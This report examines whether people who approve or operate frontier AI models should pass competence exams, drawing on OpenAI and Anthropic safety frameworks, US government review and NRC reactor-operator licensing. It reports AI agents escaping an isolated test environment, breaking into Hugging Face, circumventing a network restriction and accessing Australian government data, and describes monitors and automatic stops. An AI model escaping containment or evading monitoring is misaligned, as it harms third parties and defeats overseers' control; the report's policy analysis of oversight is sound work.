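# Competence tests for the people who approve and operate frontier AI models

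## Release approvers, operators and the forms of certification

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few companies can build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at between five and ten. Each company has a handful of release approvers and many more operators. A release approver is a person whose consent the company needs before it deploys a model internally or releases it to the public. An operator is a person who runs, tests or monitors a model and can intervene while it is working.

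Pilots, surgeons and reactor operators must pass examinations before they can do their jobs. There is no established equivalent examination for the people who approve or operate frontier AI models. Whether they should have to pass one, and whether the approver's test should be harder, depends on what each person does and what a certificate would show.

### Four decisions about one model

The history of Astra, which OpenAI prepared for release in the summer of 2026, illustrates where someone has to give approval.

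The earliest point of approval is the start of a large training run. Much of the later training of a frontier model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, possibly using software tools throughout, and a grader scores the results. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped this kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. In August OpenAI said that its largest planned run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It restarted a large run, for a future version of Astra, on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By November approval had also become a technical precondition for much smaller jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence,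 that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Deployment inside the company comes next, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and public release. The risk changes because employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explained. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model keeps to what its developers intend, before broader internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies have become more open about external releases, but that the factors behind internal deployment remain far more obscure, even though the most advanced systems often go into internal use first.

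Someone then has to approve the public release. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework, but that the safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence was a test of attempts to talk the model past its cyber restrictions, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An approver who relies on that result has to understand its limits. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and separate classifiers back up the model's own refusals, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The approver need not have run the test, but must know which of these assumptions affects the estimate most.

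The decision to restore a model after a pause is the easiest to overlook. ITHome reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them got around a network restriction. Whoever ends such a pause must judge whether the fault is gone and whether the repair has introduced another, which is a narrower question than the one at release. Ordinary staff make smaller versions of the same decision. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a long working session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

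### Operator, shift supervisor, approver

That user is acting, for a minute or two, as an operator. The September incident is a fuller example. The monitoring system flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The responder's job is to read what the model did, decide whether it was harmless, and stop the run if it was not. A run stops automatically if staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and the stopping mechanism in OpenAI's *Control Room* cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Because of the automatic stop, an operator who hesitates too long loses the company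 only some training time, so clearing a real alert is the more serious error.

A shift supervisor directs the operators while events are unfolding. The clearest example is the senior operator in a nuclear control room. The counterpart at an AI company would be the person who, when five alerts arrive together, decides which responder reads which transcript and when to stop everything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) takes two ideas from the study of human organisations that describe this job well. "Span of control" is the number of subordinates one manager can handle or, for AI, the number of agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. An "authority gradient" is a gap in rank or experience steep enough that junior people keep their doubts to themselves. A supervisor who knows everything the operators know can still oversee too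 many agents or leave junior staff unwilling to voice doubts.

A release approver decides whether a model can be released, but does not direct anyone in real time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Under that version, the approvers were the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. They received a report on the model's capabilities, along with internal feedback and any external feedback, and made the final decision. They then had to share the decision with the board and a separate trust before going ahead.

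Release approvers make written judgements that model evaluations cannot settle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats whether a model has crossed a capability threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, because some evaluations can rule out dangerous ability but none alone can establish it. OpenAI also undertakes to record why it accepts the remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Anticipating how one's own reasoning could fail is an unusual skill, and nothing in an operator's daily work exercises it.

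### What a licence is, and how an examination comes about

American states have regulated occupations for well over a century and distinguish three instruments that people often confuse. The table follows the definitions in the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) and FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 26. Professions and Occupations, § 3101a. Definitions*, but adds employers to the bodies that certify.

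| Form | Who grants it | What the person must show | Position of someone without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority | Set qualifications, often including an examination | May not do the work; in Vermont, practice without one is unlawful |
| Certification | An employer, an independent body or, in some occupations, the state | That he or she meets a standard of competence | May do the work, but may not claim the certified title |
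| Registration | A public authority | Name, address and services offered; no test needed | May not begin until he or she has notified the authority |

A credential's name does not always show whether it is a certification or a licence. In many American states, a "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a nursing home, so the National Governors Association classes it as a licence. In AI policy, "licence" usually means permission for a product or a company. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power to propose a system in which government clears a frontier model before it reaches the market. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes a "release gate" at which a regulator could in time authorise deployment or require more tests. Either scheme could operate without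 anyone examining the people inside the company who approve the release.

The National Governors Association cites four conditions from Nebraska for when a state should go as far as licensing a person. The work must carry enough potential harm to the public to justify restricting entry; practitioners must be highly independent and hard to supervise closely; the scope of practice must be clear enough to separate from other regulated professions; and the work must not consist mainly of things that anybody may do. A release approver easily meets the condition on harm, and meets the one on independence better than an operator does, since an operator can have a supervisor in the room. The condition on scope is harder to meet because a chief executive who approves a release is also deciding about money, timing and the company's reputation, and it is not obvious which of those acts would count as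 practising the licensed occupation.

An authority or employer that decides to examine people starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of a role's tasks and the knowledge and abilities each one needs. The examiners use it to draw up a body of knowledge, the agreed list of what a competent practitioner must know, and write questions against that list. AI safety may not have enough settled material for such a list, since Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier risks. The examiners also need a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as competent. They commonly set it with an Angoff study, in which a panel of practitioners estimates the probability that a barely competent candidate would get each question right. If those estimates average 0.72 over a hundred questions, the pass mark is 72. Licensing and certification exams both rely on job analysis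 and Angoff studies, according to *Certification vs Licensure Exams*, a guide by the testing company Assessment Systems, so we can't infer much about a test's quality from the legal force of its credential. Requalification, the periodic retraining and retesting required to keep a credential, matters more the faster the subject changes.

### What "harder" could mean

Requiring a harder test for approvers than for operators can mean three things. Suppose operators have to recognise from a transcript that an agent is probing the limits of its network access.

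Examiners could test approvers on the same knowledge in more depth, asking them to explain how the monitor works and which kinds of probing it would miss. They could instead test other knowledge: whether a safety case supports its conclusion, how far a result in a simulated environment carries over to real use, and what the law requires the company to disclose. Or they could keep the same questions and raise the pass mark from 72 to 85.

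The last option is the simplest to administer and probably the least useful. A pass mark should be based on what the job requires. If the job analysis finds that approvers never read raw transcripts, an approver who scores 85 on transcript reading has proved a skill that the role does not use. Testing approvers on different knowledge fits their work best, but then calling one exam "harder" means little, because two tests with different content have no common scale. Good approvers and good operators might well fail each other's exams.

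### Whom to test, if anyone

The argument for testing approvers more strictly than operators is that their mistakes can affect more people. An operator's mistake usually affects one run, and a colleague or an automatic stop may catch it, while a release makes the model available to everyone at once. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about tasks handed to AI agents, want tighter controls where the effects of a task cannot be undone. The same reasoning applies to releases, because a company can withdraw a model but cannot undo what people have already done with it. The argument against stricter tests is that approvers have time and advisers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested protections. An approver who does not understand a result can ask someone who does, so a closed-book exam may test knowledge that a colleague could have supplied in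 an afternoon.

The main reason to test operators harder is that they often have no time to ask for help. A responder with half an hour to clear an alert has to rely mostly on what they already know. Their mistakes can also have effects outside the company, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time. But operators are not always so short of time. Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed that incident through its newer monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. That would give a responder time to consult many colleagues.

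Others would test neither approvers nor operators and would hold the company responsible instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the most developed case for regulating frontier developers as entities, though they argue against rules that attach to models or uses and do not discuss examining individuals. Their main objection to model-based rules is that the triggers become outdated. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. A trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, would not depend on how any one model was trained. Regulating the company would also cover activities that have little to do with a model's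 properties, such as guarding against sabotage by insiders.

Applied to people, the argument would be that an exam syllabus becomes outdated just as a compute threshold does, and that a company facing real penalties has every reason to choose competent signatories itself. The legal means to hold companies responsible already exist. OpenAI's governance framework assigns compliance to two corporate entities, one for the United States and one for the European Union. When California sued OpenAI in November, the attorney general blamed the company's "internal culture", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

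Economists who study occupational regulation have an older version of the same dispute. The Mackinac Center, an American free-market think tank, draws on a 1980 classification that separates input regulation, which decides who may enter an occupation, from output regulation, which lets anyone in and forces out those whose work falls short. Output regulation costs less and excludes nobody unfairly. But it acts only after failures happen, so it needs them to be visible and survivable. This is a serious weakness for the worst outcomes that frontier developers plan against. Regulators can also regulate a company and still require tests for individuals. Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial services as a model of entity-based regulation, and many individuals in that industry must pass exams.

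The remaining proposal is to assess the approvers as a group. OpenAI's framework covers four kinds of risk (cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control). One person is unlikely to be expert in all of them, but a well-chosen group can be. Group certification fits awkwardly with licensing law. Vermont's statute defines a licence as an individual and nontransferable authorisation, and a committee's certificate would be in doubt whenever a member left. Individual exams, however, don't test how members decide together. Five people could each pass and still approve a bad release because the most junior of them, who had spotted the flaw, did not want to contradict the chief executive.

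## Who signs at frontier AI companies, and what went wrong in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that gives particular posts and committees the power to approve a model. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and this report describes version 3.4, from July 2026.

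| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in one report on capabilities and one on safeguards | In-house experts, in a Risk Report |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Decides | The chief executive or a person he or she designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Checks the decision | The board, which may reverse it | The board and a separate trust, which learn of it afterwards and in one case must approve it |

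### Advice and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests, and the company chooses in advance the score on each test that suggests a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads the results and decides whether the model has reached that level. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders. It then reads the report on safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger protections.

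The group cannot block a release. The chief executive or the designee makes every final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A test for "the approver" at OpenAI could therefore target the chief executive or the group. Testing only one would be incomplete, because the chief executive may rely on the group's summary of the evidence but is free to reject its advice.

The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and rotates the chair. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* identified the chair at the time as Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. A spokesperson defended the rotation, saying it balances continuity with fresh perspectives. It would be hard to combine with a demanding certificate, since one that took six months to earn would use up half a term.

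Both the group and the chief executive depend on the staff below them, and they can consult an expert only while the company employs one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a promise about directors' safety and security decisions. Directors must consider only the company's mission in these decisions, not stockholders' financial interests, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The promise addresses the incentives of the people who can overrule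 a release, but it binds only directors, and the chief executive can designate someone who isn't a director to make the release decision.

### Two signatures at Anthropic, and sometimes more

Anthropic's current policy keeps the two approvers from the earlier version but makes an exception for arguments about competitors. Anthropic might argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because rivals already offer something similar. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

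The exception is well placed, because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument the easiest to believe. OpenAI's framework permits a similar argument. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the other developer. The framework does not require an additional approver for this.

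The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually broad job, and a job analysis of the post would include the work of an engineer, a lawyer and an ombudsman. The officer approves deployments, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts and receives complaints that someone has broken the policy. Staff can take a complaint to someone else, and a board member must be available to hear any complaint about the officer.

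Some questions in a competence test would have no agreed answer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An examiner could ask candidates how they would approach such a judgement but could not mark their conclusion right or wrong.

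### What the documents ask of the people

The parts of the two documents that create these posts don't require holders to have any qualification or pass any test. OpenAI wants its advisory group to bring "a diversity of perspectives to evaluate the strength of evidence", and otherwise specifies only how leadership appoints members and how long they serve. Anthropic describes its officer as "a designated member of staff" and lists the duties.

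Anthropic asks far more of the outsiders who review its Risk Reports than of the two officials who make the decision. The reviewers, who publish comments, must have "significant experience and expertise regarding evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities and propensities", and Anthropic considers it particularly important that they know how such evaluations can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The officials face no comparable written standard of knowledge. This difference has practical reasons, since a company knows its own executives and cannot ask them to have no financial interest in it. But the standard for reviewers already roughly specifies what an approver should know.

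OpenAI comes closest to a competence test when it writes about operators. Its framework suggests that one way to show a monitoring system works is through studies in which users "with the relevant level of expertise" reliably understand the warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study would be a practical test of operators, but OpenAI offers it as an example, not a requirement. The framework suggests no similar study of whether the advisory group or the chief executive understands a report on safeguards.

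The same document gave safety drills a lower priority because OpenAI preferred to keep attacking its own safeguards and measuring how well they held. Drills are much closer to requalification because they test whether people know what to do when a safeguard fails, while such attacks mainly test the safeguards.

In December 2025, OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group that would bring in experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025).

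### Government reviewers

Since June 2026, federal officials have also had a part in releases. Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret and that the reviewers worked for the first eight weeks without published criteria. Participation is voluntary, but the government has other means of pressure. In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI restricted the rollout of GPT-5.6 for two weeks.

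Dean Ball, a former White House staffer and co-author of the proposal to regulate frontier developers as entities, argues that the result amounts to a licensing system. He objects partly to the reviewers' lack of experience, writing in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that "Nobody I know in the Trump administration has any frontier AI experience." The government had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its technical body for AI, but senior officials fired him within days. Ball's post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI, one of the companies whose releases the government was restricting.

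Ball also complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a model approved. He expects officials to refuse every request until a standard exists. Replacing the officials with experts would not solve this, because an expert without criteria can offer only a personal opinion. An entry examination would not have kept the dismissed official in his job either. Ball also believes that people can learn what good AI safety looks like only from real-world experience, which is an argument for choosing reviewers by their record rather than by a written exam.

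De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but thinks the problem is the procedure. She wants published thresholds, written reasons, a right of appeal and a time limit on reviews, after which a company may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. None of her five questions is about the reviewers' expertise. Her diagnosis seems stronger than Ball's on the evidence of the summer, since even a well-informed developer could not have predicted which models the government would restrict. Ball's point would matter more once criteria existed, because somebody would have to apply them.

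### The Hugging Face evaluation

The July attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI staff were testing the cyber abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI has admitted that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

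The operators' tools gave them no alert to misread, and OpenAI's replay of the incident suggests that its newer monitoring would have closed that gap. The human error was made earlier, by whoever agreed to run the evaluation with isolation as the main barrier. OpenAI now says the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

Someone who knew OpenAI's rules thoroughly might have made the same decision, and the person who approved the test could have passed an exam based on those rules. Under the framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a "Critical" one also needs them during development. OpenAI placed no model at the Critical level before Astra. Even where the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model, staff can meet the requirement by establishing one or more of several claims, such as that monitoring is effective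 or that the system's architecture leaves the model no way to cause harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a less forgiving account in the lawsuit he filed in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In Bonta's view, OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the people involved had the knowledge they needed but lacked the incentive to act on it.

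CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had been escaping before the attack. That wording leaves the cause open. Someone who missed the signs may need training or a better display, but someone who saw them and carried on needs a reason to stop, which no examination supplies. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

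### Earlier incidents, and who knew of them

OpenAI's agents had entered someone else's systems before the Hugging Face attack. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. ITPro includes the company's admission of an Australian breach among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face revelations.

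The type of failure in the Australian case depends on when someone at OpenAI first noticed the access. If staff found it only when they searched old records after July, the failure was again in monitoring. If someone knew in June, the people responsible for disclosure, not the operators, made the wrong decision about whom to tell. A prompt internal warning could also have reached whoever approved the July evaluation. OpenAI has said it reviewed its models' activity more broadly, notified the affected organisations and published its findings.

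OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is a count of the company's own reports, not of confirmed attacks. The state wanted more detail. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and shared information.

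The dispute matters to anyone who wants to write an exam for operators. Eighty cases in which a test got out of hand, with the logs and a record of what the staff did, would be excellent material for a job analysis and for realistic questions. Only OpenAI could currently write an exam based on this material.

### An omission that an exam could catch

An older and much smaller error is a better example of a gap in technical knowledge. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These included best-of-N sampling, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

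Leaving out these techniques makes a model look weaker than it is. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of independent attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one success. The testers omitted the techniques, but an approver who knew them could have noticed that they were missing from the report.

Both could learn this in an afternoon, and an examiner could test it with a single question. Anthropic considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models low and began to track such gaps systematically. Such a checklist may help as much as an exam, since it also reminds experts to use a technique they know but might forget to apply.

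### Astra and its successor

The people who approved Astra worked with rules that OpenAI was still revising. In April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the Critical level, it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. By 18 August 2026 it had determined that Astra might already have reached it, and the update was still in progress. An approver who took an exam that summer would have studied a framework that OpenAI already considered inadequate for deciding whether to approve Astra.

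OpenAI shelved the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after the approvers judged the evidence insufficient to release it. The company says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

That decision ran against a strong financial incentive. Ball points out that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. But two months after Hugging Face, the company also had strong reasons to be cautious. One refusal is not enough to tell whether the approvers were skilled or merely under scrutiny. An approver who rejected every model would have refused this one too, and nobody can observe the harm a release would have caused. Judging an approver's skill would take a series of decisions, including some about models that were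 safe to release.

### What has changed since July

OpenAI has since changed what its approvers must see before they sign off. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. Monitoring, which the operators in July lacked, is now mandatory for the most capable training runs.

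Outsiders will check some of the evidence. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of that promise.

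The assessors will examine models, training data and monitoring systems, and they can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm. If an assessor found that the staff who had signed off a safeguard could not explain how it worked, the evidence would consist almost entirely of conversations with employees, so OpenAI could largely decide whether the public heard about it.

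## How nuclear control rooms examine operators and supervisors

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes its release approvers pass a test, but people who work in the control room of an American nuclear power station must pass one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors, licenses each of them individually. It examines supervisors on everything operators must know, plus additional material. Its published standards are detailed enough to show what makes the supervisors' exam harder.

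### Two licences

The legal basis is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), which the NRC has amended many times. An operator's licence permits a person to manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning any apparatus that directly affects its power level or the rate of its chain reaction. A senior operator's licence also lets the holder direct other licensed operators. Both jobs require a licence, with a few exceptions, such as for trainees who handle the controls while a licensed operator is present and directing them.

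The licence is valid only at the facility for which the NRC issued it, and it lapses when the holder leaves the employer. The employer must request the exam, certify the candidate's training and show that it needs another operator, so nobody can take the exam before finding a job. The candidate must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator, and must pass a medical examination. Someone who fails can apply again after two months, then after six more, and after that only every two years.

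Such a narrow licence suits a job where the details of one plant matter as much as the physics. Much of what an operator at an AI company knows is also specific to that company, such as how its monitor displays alerts and which network connections are normal.

### Fourteen topics and seven more

The written exam for operators samples from 14 topics, including reactor theory, core design, emergency systems, radiation monitoring, the plant's operating procedures, and the principles of heat transfer and fluid mechanics. Most of the topics concern how the plant works and how it responds to changes.

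Candidates for the senior licence answer questions on all 14 and on seven more, which appear in the NRC's *§ 55.43 Written examination*:

- the conditions and limitations in the facility's licence
- the operating limits in the technical specifications, and the reasons for them
- the procedures for obtaining authority to change the plant's design or operation
- radiation hazards in normal and abnormal situations, including maintenance
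- the assessment of plant conditions and the choice of the right procedure
- the loading and rearrangement of the core
- the handling of fuel

A plant's technical specifications set the limits within which it must run and the actions its staff must take when it goes outside them. An operator has to know how an emergency pump works. A senior operator must also know how long the plant may keep running while that pump is out of service, why that limit exists, and which procedure to use when two alarms seem to call for different ones.

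The NRC makes the senior operator exam harder mainly by testing knowledge that the operator exam doesn't cover. It also tests some shared topics in more depth. For example, both groups study the technical specifications, but only senior candidates must reason from the purpose of those specifications. The overall pass mark is the same 80% for both exams.

### From job analysis to question paper

Each plant systematically analyses the duties of its operators and senior operators and uses the analysis to set learning objectives. The NRC keeps a catalogue of knowledge and abilities for each main type of reactor, several of them based on generic job and task analyses. Every entry has one importance rating for operators and another for senior operators. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, now in its twelfth revision) sets out how examiners turn a catalogue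 into an exam. For the two common types of reactor, the questions are divided as follows.

| Part of the catalogue | Operator questions | Additional senior questions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 26 | 10 |
| Plant systems | 37 | 8 |
| General knowledge, such as radiation control and emergency plans | 6 | 7 |
| Theory | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

Examiners at an NRC regional office then draw the topics at random. The standards describe a method with numbered tokens, but examiners can use a computer instead. One group for boiling-water reactors has 23 systems and needs 26 questions, so the examiner includes every system once and draws three of the 23 tokens to choose which systems get a second question. The examiner then draws the category of knowledge, followed by the individual entry. Examiners normally skip entries with an importance rating below 2.5.

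A plant can ask the NRC to remove exam topics that do not apply to its design. It cannot have a topic removed just because its trainers never taught it, since one purpose of the exam is to expose gaps in a plant's training. When a topic must be replaced, the NRC's chief examiner draws the new one at random. If the plant could choose it, trainers would soon learn which subjects they could neglect.

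NRC examiners and their contractors once wrote all of these exams. Plants may now write their own, and most of the arrangements for writing questions exist because of that change. *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2021), the NRC's collection of answers to industry questions, acknowledges that the change created weaknesses in independence, security and public confidence. To limit them, the NRC outlines each exam, the plant writes questions to fit the outline, and the NRC must approve the exam before anyone takes it. Plant employees and contractors who know the contents must sign a security agreement and may not coach the candidates on technical matters. To protect independence, the NRC also refused to let a plant's writers work alongside its chief examiner at a regional office. It does not certify the writers, but each regional office must prepare one complete exam a year so that NRC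 examiners stay in practice.

This division of labour could solve the problem that only OpenAI can currently use its incident records to write an exam. A regulator could draw the topics and approve the questions that the company writes from its logs. But the nuclear arrangement depends on examiners who know reactors well enough to reject a bad question. If Dean Ball is right that the officials now reviewing frontier models lack experience with them, the government would first have to hire examiners who know the models that well.

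The questions are all multiple choice, with four options and one correct answer. No more than 75% may come from the plant's bank of old questions, and at least ten must be new and test understanding or analysis instead of memory. Writers aim for questions that 70% to 90% of candidates would get right, a range centred on the pass mark of 80%. The NRC keeps that pass mark fixed and has writers adjust the questions to suit it, whereas an Angoff study starts with the questions and works out the pass mark from them.

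An average difficulty of 80% is not enough by itself. If every candidate could answer half of the questions and only 60% could answer each of the others, the average would be right, but examiners would learn nothing from the easy half and the hard half would be unfair. According to the standards, specialists underestimate the difficulty of questions in their own field, so a reviewer's estimate is probably more accurate than the writer's. Reviewers also ask whether someone could do the job safely and effectively without being able to answer the question, a check that would improve many exams.

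The target date for the exam outline is at least 195 days before the exam. The standards also include guidelines for freezing a plant's procedures ahead of the exam, since revising a procedure can change a correct answer. OpenAI was still revising its safety framework in the summer of 2026, so it had no fixed text for an exam to use.

### What makes a question senior-level

Writers who have to make an exam harder can easily end up writing obscure questions. To guard against this, the NRC requires each senior question to be linked to either one of the seven additional topics or a documented duty that only seniors perform. For the two topics that cause the most confusion, it provides flowcharts for screening out questions that an operator should be able to answer.

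The flowchart for technical specifications starts with what operators must know: the safety limits, any action the specifications require within an hour, and the text above a double line in the specifications, which gives each limit and when it applies. A question that a candidate could answer from any of these alone, or from general knowledge of the plant's systems, belongs in the operator's paper. A senior question requires the candidate to apply the rules below the line, or to use the reasons behind a limit to decide what the limit requires.

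An NRC example shows why the reasons behind a rule matter. One plant's specification requires staff to stop moving irradiated fuel immediately if the water in the storage pool falls below its limit. Staff who followed this literally would leave a fuel assembly hanging mid-move. The document that explains the specification allows the crew to move an assembly to a safe position, so the correct response is to complete the movement in progress and then stop.

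The second flowchart covers the choice of procedure. An operator should know how a system works, which actions to take immediately, which conditions require a given emergency procedure, and what the procedure is meant to achieve. A senior operator must know what the procedure contains in enough detail to select the right section, recognise when to use an attachment, or choose the correct branch at a decision point.

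The same distinction would apply to an AI company's rules. Suppose a policy requires staff to stop a training run as soon as its monitoring fails. Examiners would ask an operator what counts as a failure. They would give a supervisor a case in which stopping immediately destroys the only record of what the model had been doing, and ask what the policy's purpose requires.

Even a careful review can miss a question set at the wrong level. If a plant or candidate points out such a mistake afterwards and can show it, the NRC will consider changing the results. It is stricter about other complaints. For example, it keeps a question that turns out to test trivia, because the NRC and the plant agreed beforehand that it didn't.

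### Scores, floors and luck

An operator who wants to move up can ask the NRC to waive the first 75 questions and take only the senior ones.

| Candidate | Questions | Time allowed | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 75 | 6 hours | 80% |
| Senior, full exam | 100 | 9 hours | 80% overall, and 70% on the 25 senior questions |
| Operator moving up | 25 | 3 hours | 80% |

Because of the separate 70% floor on the senior questions, a candidate can fail despite a passing overall score. Someone who answers 70 of the 75 operator questions and 16 of the 25 senior ones correctly scores 86% overall, which is above the pass mark, but fails with only 64% on the senior questions. Without the floor, this candidate would have earned a licence to supervise largely by knowing the operator's job.

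A candidate taking the full exam must get 18 of the 25 senior questions right, since 70% of 25 is 17.5. An operator moving up needs 20. A score of 18 or 19 on the same questions can therefore pass a newcomer and fail an experienced operator. The rule is consistent in that both must score 80% on their whole paper, but the operator moving up has no other questions to make up for a weak senior score.

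The full exam has no corresponding minimum score for the operator questions. A candidate who gets all 25 senior questions right needs only 55 of the other 75 to reach 80% overall. That is 73% on the operator's paper, which would be a failing score for an operator. Few people are likely to score so unevenly, and the practical tests might catch them. Still, a supervisor can pass the written exam while knowing less about the plant than the NRC requires of the operators they supervise.

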